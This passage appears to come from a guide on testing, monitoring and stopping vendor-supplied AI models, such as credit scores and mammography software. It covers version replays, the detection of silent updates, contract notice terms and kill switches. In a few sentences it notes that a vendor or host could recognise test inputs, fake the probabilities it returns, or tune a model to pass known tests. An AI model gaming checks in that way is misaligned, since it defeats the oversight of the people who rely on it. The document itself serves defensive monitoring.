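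The limited release might apply version 4 to one applicant in ten, chosen at random, for two weeks. That is 280 people, too few to reveal a rare fault but enough to check that refusal letters give the right reasons and that loan officers understand the new scores. Two identical applicants could get different answers during those weeks, so a loan officer should review everyone whom version 4 refuses but version 3 would have accepted.

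The lender might complete these steps and approve the change on day 75 of a 90-day notice period. A 60-day watch period would then end on day 135, which is 45 days after the vendor withdraws version 3. If the lender found a fault during those 45 days, it would have no earlier version to return to. The contract can prevent this by requiring the vendor to keep version 3 running for 60 days after the lender switches.

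### When a better version gets old cases wrong

The replay step needs to compare more than averages, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The study ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 117,709 screening examinations from two Norwegian centres. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 indicating a high risk of cancer.

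The new version was better than version 1.7 by the usual measures. Its AUC for the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening was 0.976, up from 0.949, and it gave the top score to 689 of these cancers, up from 642.

Version 2.1 raised 58 cancers to the top score but lowered 11 others from it, which gives the net gain of 47. In a Swedish trial of version 1.7, two radiologists read each examination with the top score, and one read each of the others. Under that arrangement, one radiologist instead of two would have read each of the 11 women's examinations. Not all of these cancers were subtle, since in three of the 11 cases both radiologists had independently rated the images as at least moderately suspicious.

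The averages were even more misleading for the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening round that had not found them. Version 1.7 gave 90 of them the top score and version 2.1 gave it to 89, but 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. Those 24 were more than a quarter of the interval cancers that the old version had rated highest.

Larsen and colleagues also looked at 3,071 past false positives, examinations after which radiologists had recalled a woman who turned out not to have cancer. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 31.4 percent of them, up from 25.2 percent with the earlier version. Across all examinations, the share rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. The rise among false positives suggests that the new version would more often give the top score to examinations that a radiologist wrongly finds suspicious. It doesn't measure how many false alarms the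 new version would cause, because the radiologists had made those recalls without the program. All the images came from one make of machine, so a hospital with other equipment could see different results.

A reversal is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The lender can count reversals only by running both versions on the same cases and comparing them one by one. For the cancers found at screening, treating the top score as the right answer, the comparison looks like this:

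| | Version 2.1: top score | Version 2.1: lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.7: top score | 631 | 11 reversals |
| Version 1.7: lower score | 58 improvements | 37 |

Separate accuracy reports for the two versions would not contain this information. If they showed only that version 1.7 gave the top score to 642 of the 737 cancers and version 2.1 gave it to 689, the number of reversals could be anywhere from 0 to 48.

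Only the cases that changed help to decide which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, about half of the 69 changes would be improvements, and 95% of the time the number would fall between 26 and 43. The actual number was 58, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain. This comparison is called McNemar's test. The interval cancers had 23 improvements and 24 reversals, which is about what chance would produce.

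The next task is to weigh the reversals. Suppose the lender earns $300 from a borrower who repays and loses $3,450 on one who defaults, which makes 8 percent its break-even risk. It replays 3,000 past loans that version 3 would still approve, and version 4 refuses 74 of them. Sixty of those borrowers repaid and 14 defaulted. Refusing the 60 would have cost $18,000, and refusing the 14 would have saved $48,300, so version 4 comes out $30,300 ahead. (The replay says nothing about people whom version 3 refused and version 4 would accept, because they never had a loan to repay.)

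This calculation treats each wrongly refused borrower as a $300 loss, which may be a mistake. If 45 of the 60 are pensioners whose pension payments the new bank-statement reader has misread, the lender has found a fault that needs repair, and perhaps unlawful discrimination, however much money version 4 saves. Somebody therefore has to read the reversals and look for a common cause. The lender should also list in advance the reversals it considers harmful whatever the total, such as refusing a person who scored below 4 percent on version 3 and repaid.

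### How many cases are enough

Suppose the lender replays 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no harmful reversal. The true rate could still be about 1 percent. If it were exactly 1 percent, each application would have a 99 percent chance of passing, and the chance that all 300 passed would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 percent. A clean result on 300 cases therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. A quick approximation for any clean test is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

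With 3,000 cases, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.1 percent. For a lender that decides 200 applications a day, the limit falls from two harmful reversals a day to one every five days.

| Cases replayed | Harmful reversals found | True rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |

The larger test takes little staff time if a computer can identify the reversals by comparing scores with repayment records. If people have to check each case, at five minutes per bank statement, 300 statements take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours.

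A larger test also makes a rule of "no harmful reversals" harder to pass. A version that causes one harmful reversal in 2,000 applications would fail a 3,000-case test under that rule nearly four times in five. If the lender can accept a rate of 0.16 percent, it should allow one harmful reversal and have someone investigate the cause.

Which cases a hospital should count depends on the harm it wants to limit. To limit the rate at which cancers lose the top score, it has to count cancers rather than examinations. The Norwegian data contained one screen-detected cancer per 160 examinations, so a hospital would need about 48,000 examinations to collect 300 cancers. A small hospital with 60 known cancers on file would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no reversal at all, even if the true rate were the 1.5 percent found in the Norwegian comparison. Hospitals with few cases would do better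 to pool their tests if they use similar machines.

These limits also assume that the lender draws its cases at random from the kind of applications it will receive. A set of difficult cases collected by staff is good for exposing faults, but the share that fails isn't an estimate of the failure rate among ordinary applicants. The lender needs both sets of cases and should report their results separately.

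### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Repeating the whole procedure for every small improvement would be wasteful. Under American medical-device law, a manufacturer can make the changes listed in a predetermined change control plan without a new submission for each. The FDA has been able to authorise such a plan together with a device since December 2022. It finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

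A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model to read images from another make of scanner. It also states whether every hospital will get the same update or each will get a local one. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and in combination, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

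If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. The device must also keep its intended use, so a program that detects breast cancer could not be changed under its plan to detect heart disease instead. The usual rules apply to any change outside the plan.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they use it. Manufacturers should revise the labelling with each change. Hospitals therefore learn about a change, but the plan gives them no veto or time to test it. Since results can differ between imaging machines, as they did in the Swiss mammography test, a hospital has reason to run its own replay.

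By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but only a small minority had such a plan. Before buying a device, a hospital can check the agency's public database of clearances to see whether the FDA authorised a plan for it.

A lender can use the same idea in its contract. It might let the vendor recalibrate the score every quarter without approval, as long as the correction adds or subtracts no more than 0.05 on the logit scale and the vendor sends the test results within a day. An upward correction of 0.05 would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 8 percent to about 7.6 percent on the old scores. The credit head can decide once whether that is tolerable. Several corrections in the same direction would add up, so the contract also needs a yearly limit.

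### Notice terms in American government contracts

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has published terms for changes to large language models. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) traces the clause from a first draft in March 2026 through a revised proposal on 17 June to the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

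The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would not cover a purely numerical credit-scoring model, but a lender can use the same terms in a contract for any model.

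GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required 30 days' notice of only a few planned changes, mainly changes to the AI systems a contractor had disclosed and to their suppliers. The June proposal extended this requirement to any planned material change that affected the service, including one to a model. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the contractor had to describe in each notice the change, the systems affected, any negative impacts, how it had evaluated the change and any means of undoing it. The proposal also added a requirement for immediate notice of emergency changes.

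| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 proposal | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change | 30 days' notice, for changes to disclosed systems and suppliers | 30 days' notice of any material change | 30 days' notice of a material change |
| Harmful change | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | Same | Same |
| Access to the successor model beside the old one | Reasonable effort; 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Reasonable efforts; a minimum evaluation period | Reasonable efforts; 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor |
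| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |

The seven-day period gives no advance warning, because it starts only when the contractor identifies the harm. A contractor that never tests its service may never have anything to report. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that contractors who build on another company's model often don't know that it has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition wanted to limit both notice duties to changes that a contractor knows of or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures.

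The Coalition is right that a contractor can't give 30 days' notice of a change that nobody told it about. The argument is weaker for harmful changes, because a contractor can run its own test cases every day and notice when the answers get worse. The Coalition's wording would not require this testing.

The final clause makes an allowance for contractors when the developer of the underlying model retires it. The contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Zava gives an example of the time this leaves. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that took the full five business days would have left its customer 54 days. OpenAI had also scheduled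 the shutdown of its evaluation tools for 30 November, so a customer that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests while changing models. The lender should keep its stored cases and scoring method on its own systems.

A 30-day evaluation period is long enough for a replay and a shadow run of two or three weeks, but not for a limited release as well. The 15 days for minor versions are barely enough for the replay. A contractor that has made reasonable efforts can give even less time without breaching the clause. A private buyer that wants certainty should ask for a fixed number of days, counted from its first successful call to the new version.

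GSA's terms protect the government most strongly on testing. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. The March draft let the government withhold the test cases from contractors, which would have prevented them from tuning a model to pass. It also required contractors to provide the tools for these tests, but Zava reports that the final clause requires only best efforts. If the government dislikes the results, it can suspend use of the model, but none of these notice terms lets it keep the old version.

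### An update that customers could not hold back

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. This was an ordinary software failure, but many of the affected customers had thought they controlled updates.

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer. They could choose to run a sensor one or two versions behind the newest, so that other customers would run into any faults first. But that choice did not cover content updates, which tell the sensor what signs of attack to look for. CrowdStrike sent these updates to all customers at once, and one such update caused the crash.

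CrowdStrike's analysis of the cause found that the new content relied on 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The sensor crashed when it tried to read the missing input, and this crashed Windows. Earlier content of the same type had worked because it never used the last input. An automatic checker approved the new file because the checker was also designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be supplied.

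CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could not start properly and therefore could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company later began releasing content updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

A right to approve "new versions" would not have helped these customers, because the vendor's definition of a version excluded the file that caused the damage. The lender's score might depend on a similar file. Suppose the bank-statement reader uses a list of gambling businesses that the vendor updates every night. If the vendor adds a supermarket chain that also sells lottery tickets, thousands of ordinary shoppers will look like gamblers the next morning, even though the model, the prompt and the version number have not changed.

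The contract's definition of a version therefore has to include such lists. The lender can't give each nightly list a 90-day review, but it can require the vendor to test each one automatically on a few hundred stored applications before it goes live. The vendor would hold back any list that changes more than a set number of decisions and apply the rest to a small share of applicants first. This would probably catch the supermarket error, although an automatic check can share a false assumption with the system it checks, as CrowdStrike's did.

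Tighter control will delay some repairs. CrowdStrike sent content quickly to stop new kinds of attack, and a customer that waited a week for each file would be exposed to those attacks for that week. Suppose the lender's vendor has a fix for a security hole. Each day without the fix brings a 1 percent chance of a data theft that would cost $2 million, so a day's delay costs $20,000 on average. Suppose also that the fix has a 5 percent chance of disturbing the scores, which would cost $20,000 an hour until someone notices and reverses it.

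If the lender would notice a fault within four hours, installing an untested fix has an expected cost of $4,000, so it would be a mistake to spend $20,000 delaying the fix for a day of tests. If the fault is subtle and would go unnoticed for ten days, the expected cost is $240,000, and the tests are well worth the delay. How long a fault would last therefore matters as much as how likely it is. A lender that can spot a bad fix and undo it quickly can install repairs sooner. Even in an emergency, there is usually time for a short replay, since an hour's delay costs about $830 on these figures.

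Delaying an ordinary improvement can also do harm. In the Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 gave the top score to 47 more screen-detected cancers than version 1.7, or about one for every 2,500 examinations. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year. If the result held across the country, about 50 fewer cancers would get the top score during six months of further testing. The harm would be smaller than 50 missed cancers, because radiologists had found every cancer in the comparison without the program. A hospital that wants more time to test could run version 2.1 in the background and send examinations to a second reader if either version gives them the top score. The 11 cancers that lost the top score would then still go to a second reader, but radiologists would have more work.

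## Detecting changes the vendor did not announce

A lender whose contract promises notice of every change still needs a way to detect unannounced ones. Answers from a hosted model usually come with a version name, but the company that serves the model sets that name. The name stays the same if the company changes something by mistake or decides that a change is too small to mention.

### What a version name guarantees

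In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine model developers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose about changes. All nine developers offer model names that include a version or date. Five document a name that customers can pin, and two publish which version each alias currently points to. None lets outsiders confirm that they are getting the version the developer evaluated. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't show which results apply to gpt-5-2025-08-07, the model name customers call.

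One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so another rater might decide some borderline cases differently. The finding that no developer allows verification is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to every score of zero. The Scorecard covers what companies publish and doesn't measure how often they change models without announcing it.

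Aliases such as deepseek-chat guarantee the least about which version is running, and Replicate's content hashes the most. Replicate keeps old versions available under their hashes, so a customer can rerun a test on exactly the version it approved. A customer who can't download the files and recompute the hash still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

Even a pinned model can behave differently after a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, so an audit from 2025 would have overstated the bias.

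*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked the length of answers from 40 supposedly frozen models for at least three months each and found that it stayed stable for only eight. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 became about 4 percent shorter each month. Some of these trends may come from changes in users' questions that the analysis did not correct for. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly and found that the least stable part of the system was the amount of reasoning the model did when that amount was left up to the model.

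### Tracking the probabilities behind one word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A small change to the model may lower a token's probability from 61 to 45 percent without altering the next answer, so a test that reads only answers needs a lot of them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, read the probabilities instead. Some services return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities on request. The test works as follows:

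1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this ten times.
2. Collect another ten answers later.
3. For each token, average its log probability within each batch. If a token is missing from one answer's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
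5. Shuffle the 20 answers into two random batches of ten and recalculate S. After a thousand shuffles, the share that gave an S as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their average log probabilities are −0.50 and −1.20 in the first batch and −0.80 and −1.00 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.30 and 0.20, so S, their mean, is 0.25. If only four of the thousand shuffles give 0.25 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

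The shuffling is necessary because the probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Other customers' requests in the same batch can affect the calculation, and successive requests may go to different chips.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the test with two alternatives on 290 altered copies of five small models. The AUC here is the chance that a changed model gives a higher reading than an unchanged one.

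| Method | What it compares | Yearly cost of hourly sampling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Exam questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so collecting a batch of ten answers takes ten hours. Collecting ten answers every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still trivial.

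The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 a year for each endpoint. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect them to stay the same. Much of that share is because about four fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. But the researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and nine on the 14 run by the hosting company Fireworks.

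These are suspected changes because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's answers with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule could miss small changes and drift that spreads over several weeks.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the log probabilities that the test needs. A company can also obstruct the test. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A dishonest company could recognise the test's input, the letter "x", and return stored probabilities. The test can also miss a change that affects only later tokens,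 such as a setting that shortens long answers.

### Inputs with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the model's answers. The test uses inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice.

Such inputs are sensitive because of a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks a token. If the model gives tokens A and B raw scores a and b, and the temperature is T, the ratio of their probabilities is

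P(A) / P(B) = exp((a − b) / T)

When the scores are equal, the model picks each token half the time. Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds of A over B become about 22,000 to 1, and the model picks A almost every time. If A had already led B by 2 points, the model would have picked A before and after the update at this low temperature, and the test would have missed the change.

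Rounding and small fluctuations between requests make exact ties common enough to find, although in theory they should almost never occur. The tester sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these inputs 50 times each to record how often each answer normally appears. At each later check, the tester sends each of the five inputs three times and measures how far those frequencies have shifted. On altered copies of small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the closest rival that also read only text cost $67 and reached 0.88.

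A single check is weak evidence, because three answers to a perfectly tied input will all agree by chance one time in four, compared with one in 512 for ten answers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days when they tried the method on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, and they found eight. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI that it had redirected calls for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January.

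The method fails when the tester can't find a tie. A search of 131 mostly inexpensive endpoints found at least one usable input on 78 percent of them. The method also fails when the service hides the reasoning a model does before it answers, because the tester never sees the first token. Ties found on one model are almost useless on another, so the tester must search again after every confirmed replacement.

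Only the vendor can call the language model that reads applicants' bank statements, so the lender can't run either test on it, but it can ask the vendor to run one and share the alarms. The lender can use a simpler test for the credit score. An applicant who scored 7.95 percent is like a near-tie, because a tiny increase would push the score over the 8 percent threshold.

### A monitoring routine for the lender

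The lender could start with 600 old applications, chosen so that a third scored between 6 and 10 percent. It would then divide them into two files of 300, one for routine tests and one held in reserve, and freeze the income, debts, credit record and bank statements in each application. The test applications should look like ordinary ones, and the lender should not tell the vendor which they are, because the vendor could then treat them differently or adjust the model until they pass. The contract has to permit these tests and bar the vendor from training on the applications.

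The next task is to measure how much the scores vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. He cites an earlier study in which two unchanged OpenAI models gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions. At the lower rate, about eight of the lender's 300 cases would differ between runs even with no change to the model.

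The lender might therefore run the routine file every day for 30 days in which the vendor confirms that it has changed nothing. That gives 435 pairs of days. If the lender measures the average movement in scores between the two days in each pair and sets its alarm at the level that only four pairs exceeded, the false-alarm rate will be roughly 1 percent. This estimate is rough because each day appears in many pairs, so the lender should check it against the actual false-alarm rate after a few months.

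A rate of 1 percent is low for one test but not for frequent tests. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so hourly tests would produce about 88 false alarms, or one every four days. The staff would soon stop reading them. A second test before anyone calls the vendor removes most of them. If it also has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the numbers are as follows:

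| Schedule | False alarms a year, one test | False alarms a year, after a second test |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 88 | 0.9 |
| Daily | 3.7 | 0.04 |
| Weekly | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Suppose the score changes 0.86 times a year, the average for the 189 endpoints, and the tests catch every change. With hourly tests and no second test, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Adding a second test would raise that to about half. With daily tests and a second test, nearly all alarms would be real. Daily testing suits this lender, which would process at most about 200 applications before it noticed a change. A lender that decides 200 applications a minute would need to test more often and accept more false alarms.

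The errors are independent only if the second test uses new answers, and preferably different cases. After checking that its own software and settings haven't changed, the lender should run the second test on the reserve file. It should wait a few hours before doing so, because the second test adds little if the same overloaded server distorts both.

A vendor that gets its language model through a reseller can use a different second test. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a suspect service with one the tester trusts, such as the developer's own. They ask the suspect service five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each, then compare the frequency of each answer with stored results from the trusted service. An audit costs less than 5 cents. It uses a 5 percent significance level, so about one in 20 services running the claimed model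 would fail by chance. A different system prompt can also cause a failure even if the model is the same.

Each routine test should compare today's scores with those from the approved version, not with yesterday's. Otherwise a score could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, and by more than one point in four months, without setting off an alarm.

### Finding out whether a change matters

An alarm shows only that something has changed. In the log-probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had not moved. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave OpenAI's models the same prediction tasks about materials for 18 months and found that a single change on 20 November 2024 moved one model's average error by nearly half a unit within a day. A sensitive detector could flag both changes,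 but the firm would need to test the model on its own task to learn which one mattered.

For the lender, the most useful measure is the share of test cases whose decision has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, uses a similar measure and stresses that a share above zero isn't necessarily a failure, because some of the new decisions may be better. The measure misses changes that leave the decision the same, such as a refusal letter that now gives the wrong reason, so staff should also read a sample of letters.

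As with calibration, the lender has to check each large group of applicants separately. Suppose the scores of 12 self-employed applicants in the file rise by 2 percentage points and the other 288 fall by 0.083 points each. The average change is almost zero, but some of the 12 now face refusal. Kaplan found the same pattern when he trained two small models on harmful advice. Their answers shifted clearly on self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, but a single overall score would not have shown this.

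Kaplan also found that most of the change in one model showed in its answers only when reasoning was switched off. These were small models he had altered on purpose, so the result may not apply to a vendor's updates. It is still a good reason to run the tests with the live system's reasoning setting, and to repeat them if anyone lowers that setting to save money.

If no decision changes, the lender can record the alarm and ask the vendor for an explanation. The lender should also record that, with 300 cases, the true rate of changed decisions could still be up to about 1 percent. If any decision changes, the lender should treat the model as an unannounced new version and put it through the same replay as an announced one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes the customer's tests. Such a gate works when the customer can stay on the old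 version. After a silent update, the new version is already live, so the lender can only divert applications to its fallback while it tests.

### Permission to test

The terms of service may restrict this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall found such restrictions at six of the nine developers. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses by competitors, in language that could cover benchmarking. Together AI prohibits benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

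A lender that checks its own credit score isn't building a rival product, so a clause about competitors probably doesn't apply to it, though Cohere's wording is broad enough to leave doubt. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or research, but they suggest the protection might require non-commercial intent, which could exclude a lender. The lender should get written permission to test the service as often as it likes, keep the results, and show them to its auditors, regulators and any independent tester. The vendor needs the same permission from its upstream suppliers, or it can't promise to monitor them.

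### What a vendor can reasonably announce

When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in mid-2025, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. One of those two, the hosting company Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. A vendor could fairly argue that it can't announce every change. Engineers replace chips, update software and move traffic between servers, and most of this has no effect a customer would notice. A vendor that makes 20 such changes a week would send more than 1,000 notices a year, and the important ones would get lost.

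This is a good argument against sending a notice for every change, but not against keeping a record of each one. Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different kinds of change. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a new evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. The company would log changes to components such as filters or system prompts and disclose the log within a fixed period. They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations, and they warn that a company could tune its model to the reference tests while its behaviour drifts in ways those tests don't measure.

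The lender can put a simpler arrangement in its contract. The vendor runs an agreed file of applications after every infrastructure change and notifies the lender only if a score differs from the approved version's by more than the contract's usual limit of 0.2 percentage points. It logs everything else and opens the log when the lender reports an alarm. The lender then uses its private files to check the vendor's tests.

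Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the version that produced it. The vendor could attach a short code that changes whenever the weights, prompts, filters or numerical precision change, without revealing any of them. The lender would store the code with each score. If it later confirmed an alarm, it could look up which applicants it had scored under the new code, instead of guessing from the date of the last clean test.

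## Stopping the model and returning to an earlier version

When a lender confirms that its vendor's score has gone wrong, it should take the score out of live decisions before looking for the cause. A stop has worked once no new decision depends on the model's output, and switching off the vendor's server doesn't guarantee that. If the lender's software treats a missing score as zero, which is below the 8 percent threshold, it will approve everyone who applies. If the software stores scores for a month and reuses them, returning applicants will still get decisions based on faulty scores. The lender should therefore check its own decision log to confirm that, from some point on, every decision came from the fallback.

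### Where to put the switch

A stop control usually belongs in the lender's own routing software, which sends each application to the vendor and acts on the returned score. One setting can send every application to the fallback instead. Another can keep collecting scores but ignore them, so that staff can see whether a repair has worked, though the vendor would still receive applicants' data and probably charge for each score.

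| Place | How the stop works | Works without the vendor? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's routing | A setting diverts applications or ignores scores | Yes | Misses any system that calls the vendor by another route |
| Vendor's console | Lender's staff switch the model off on the vendor's website | No | The console may fail along with the model |
| Network access | Lender's firewall blocks the vendor's address | Yes | Cuts off every service at that address |
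| Credentials | Lender deletes its own access key or cancels it at the vendor | Deleting, yes; cancelling, usually no | Another system may hold a copy of a deleted key |
| Request to the vendor | Vendor's duty engineer switches the model off | No | Slow, and the engineer may disagree |

A network block is a good backup but a poor first way to stop a model, because the lender's software may keep waiting for scores that can't arrive. Suppose a busy lender receives 20 applications a minute, and its software waits 90 seconds for a score before giving up. After a block, about 30 applications would be waiting at any moment, which might overload the lender's own system.

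The lender needs at least one way to stop the model without the vendor, because the fault that prompts the stop may also take down the vendor's console or lead all the vendor's customers to call the same duty engineer. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an investment firm that uses outsourced trading algorithms should have the "unconditional capacity" to suspend trading without its provider's consent or intervention. The briefing doesn't bind firms, but its standard is a good one for a lender to use in its own contract.

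Some trading firms already keep their controls in-house. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms and found that many checked orders on an internal server. An order that failed a check could not leave the firm. The review lists this as good practice.

A lender that buys the score inside a larger loan-processing package may have no routing step of its own. It can still hold the package's decisions on its own server before any letter goes out. If the package sends the letters itself, the lender depends on whatever off switch the vendor provides, and should test that switch before signing the contract.

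### What the law asks of a stop

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it halt it in a safe state, through a stop button "or a similar procedure", and disregard, override or reverse individual outputs. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A vendor could therefore tell the lender to install a switch in the lender's own routing, and a lender that never read the instructions might have no way to stop the model.

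Article 14 doesn't require the stop to work when the vendor is unreachable. But according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. That would be difficult if only the vendor could switch the system off.

EU trading rules are more precise about what a stop must do. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop those from one faulty algorithm.

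ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) lets a firm combine switches with written procedures instead of connecting all its systems to one button. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset, at once.

The same standard would suit a lender. If the score is wrong only for applications that come from a price-comparison website, the duty manager should be able to stop using it for those and keep using it for the rest. This requires the lender to record the channel and model version with every application. The lender also needs to know which of its other products use the score, since a fault in personal loans may affect credit cards too.

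### Applications caught in the middle

The kill function can cancel only unexecuted orders, because a firm can't cancel a completed trade by itself. Stopping a lender's model has a similar limit, so the lender needs a plan for applications at each stage.

Applications the model has not yet scored can go to the fallback in order of arrival. If the bank-statement reader has sorted two of an applicant's four months of statements, the lender should discard the partial result and start again, since it can't tell whether the fault affected those two months. The lender also needs to hold applications that have a score but no letter. The hold has to cover the systems that send letters and payments, which are often separate and sometimes run overnight. Otherwise, a stop at 6 p.m. may not prevent 150 wrong refusals from going out at midnight.

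The lender needs to review the decisions that applicants have already received. It can rescore the people it refused and write to those it should have accepted. It usually can't take back a loan it has paid out, but it can watch those borrowers more closely and set aside more for losses.

Article 14 of the trading regulation requires trading firms to have arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and the shutdown must not create disorderly trading conditions. For a lender, the equivalent of the AI Act's "safe state" might be that every application has a recorded status and a named person responsible for it.

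### How long a stop takes

Suppose a larger lender, which offers credit at online checkouts, decides 1,200 applications an hour, and its score starts to run too high. Staff take 40 minutes to notice, 15 minutes to decide on a stop and 5 minutes to carry it out. The lender has to review all 1,200 decisions made with the faulty score in that hour, because it doesn't know in advance which ones were wrong.

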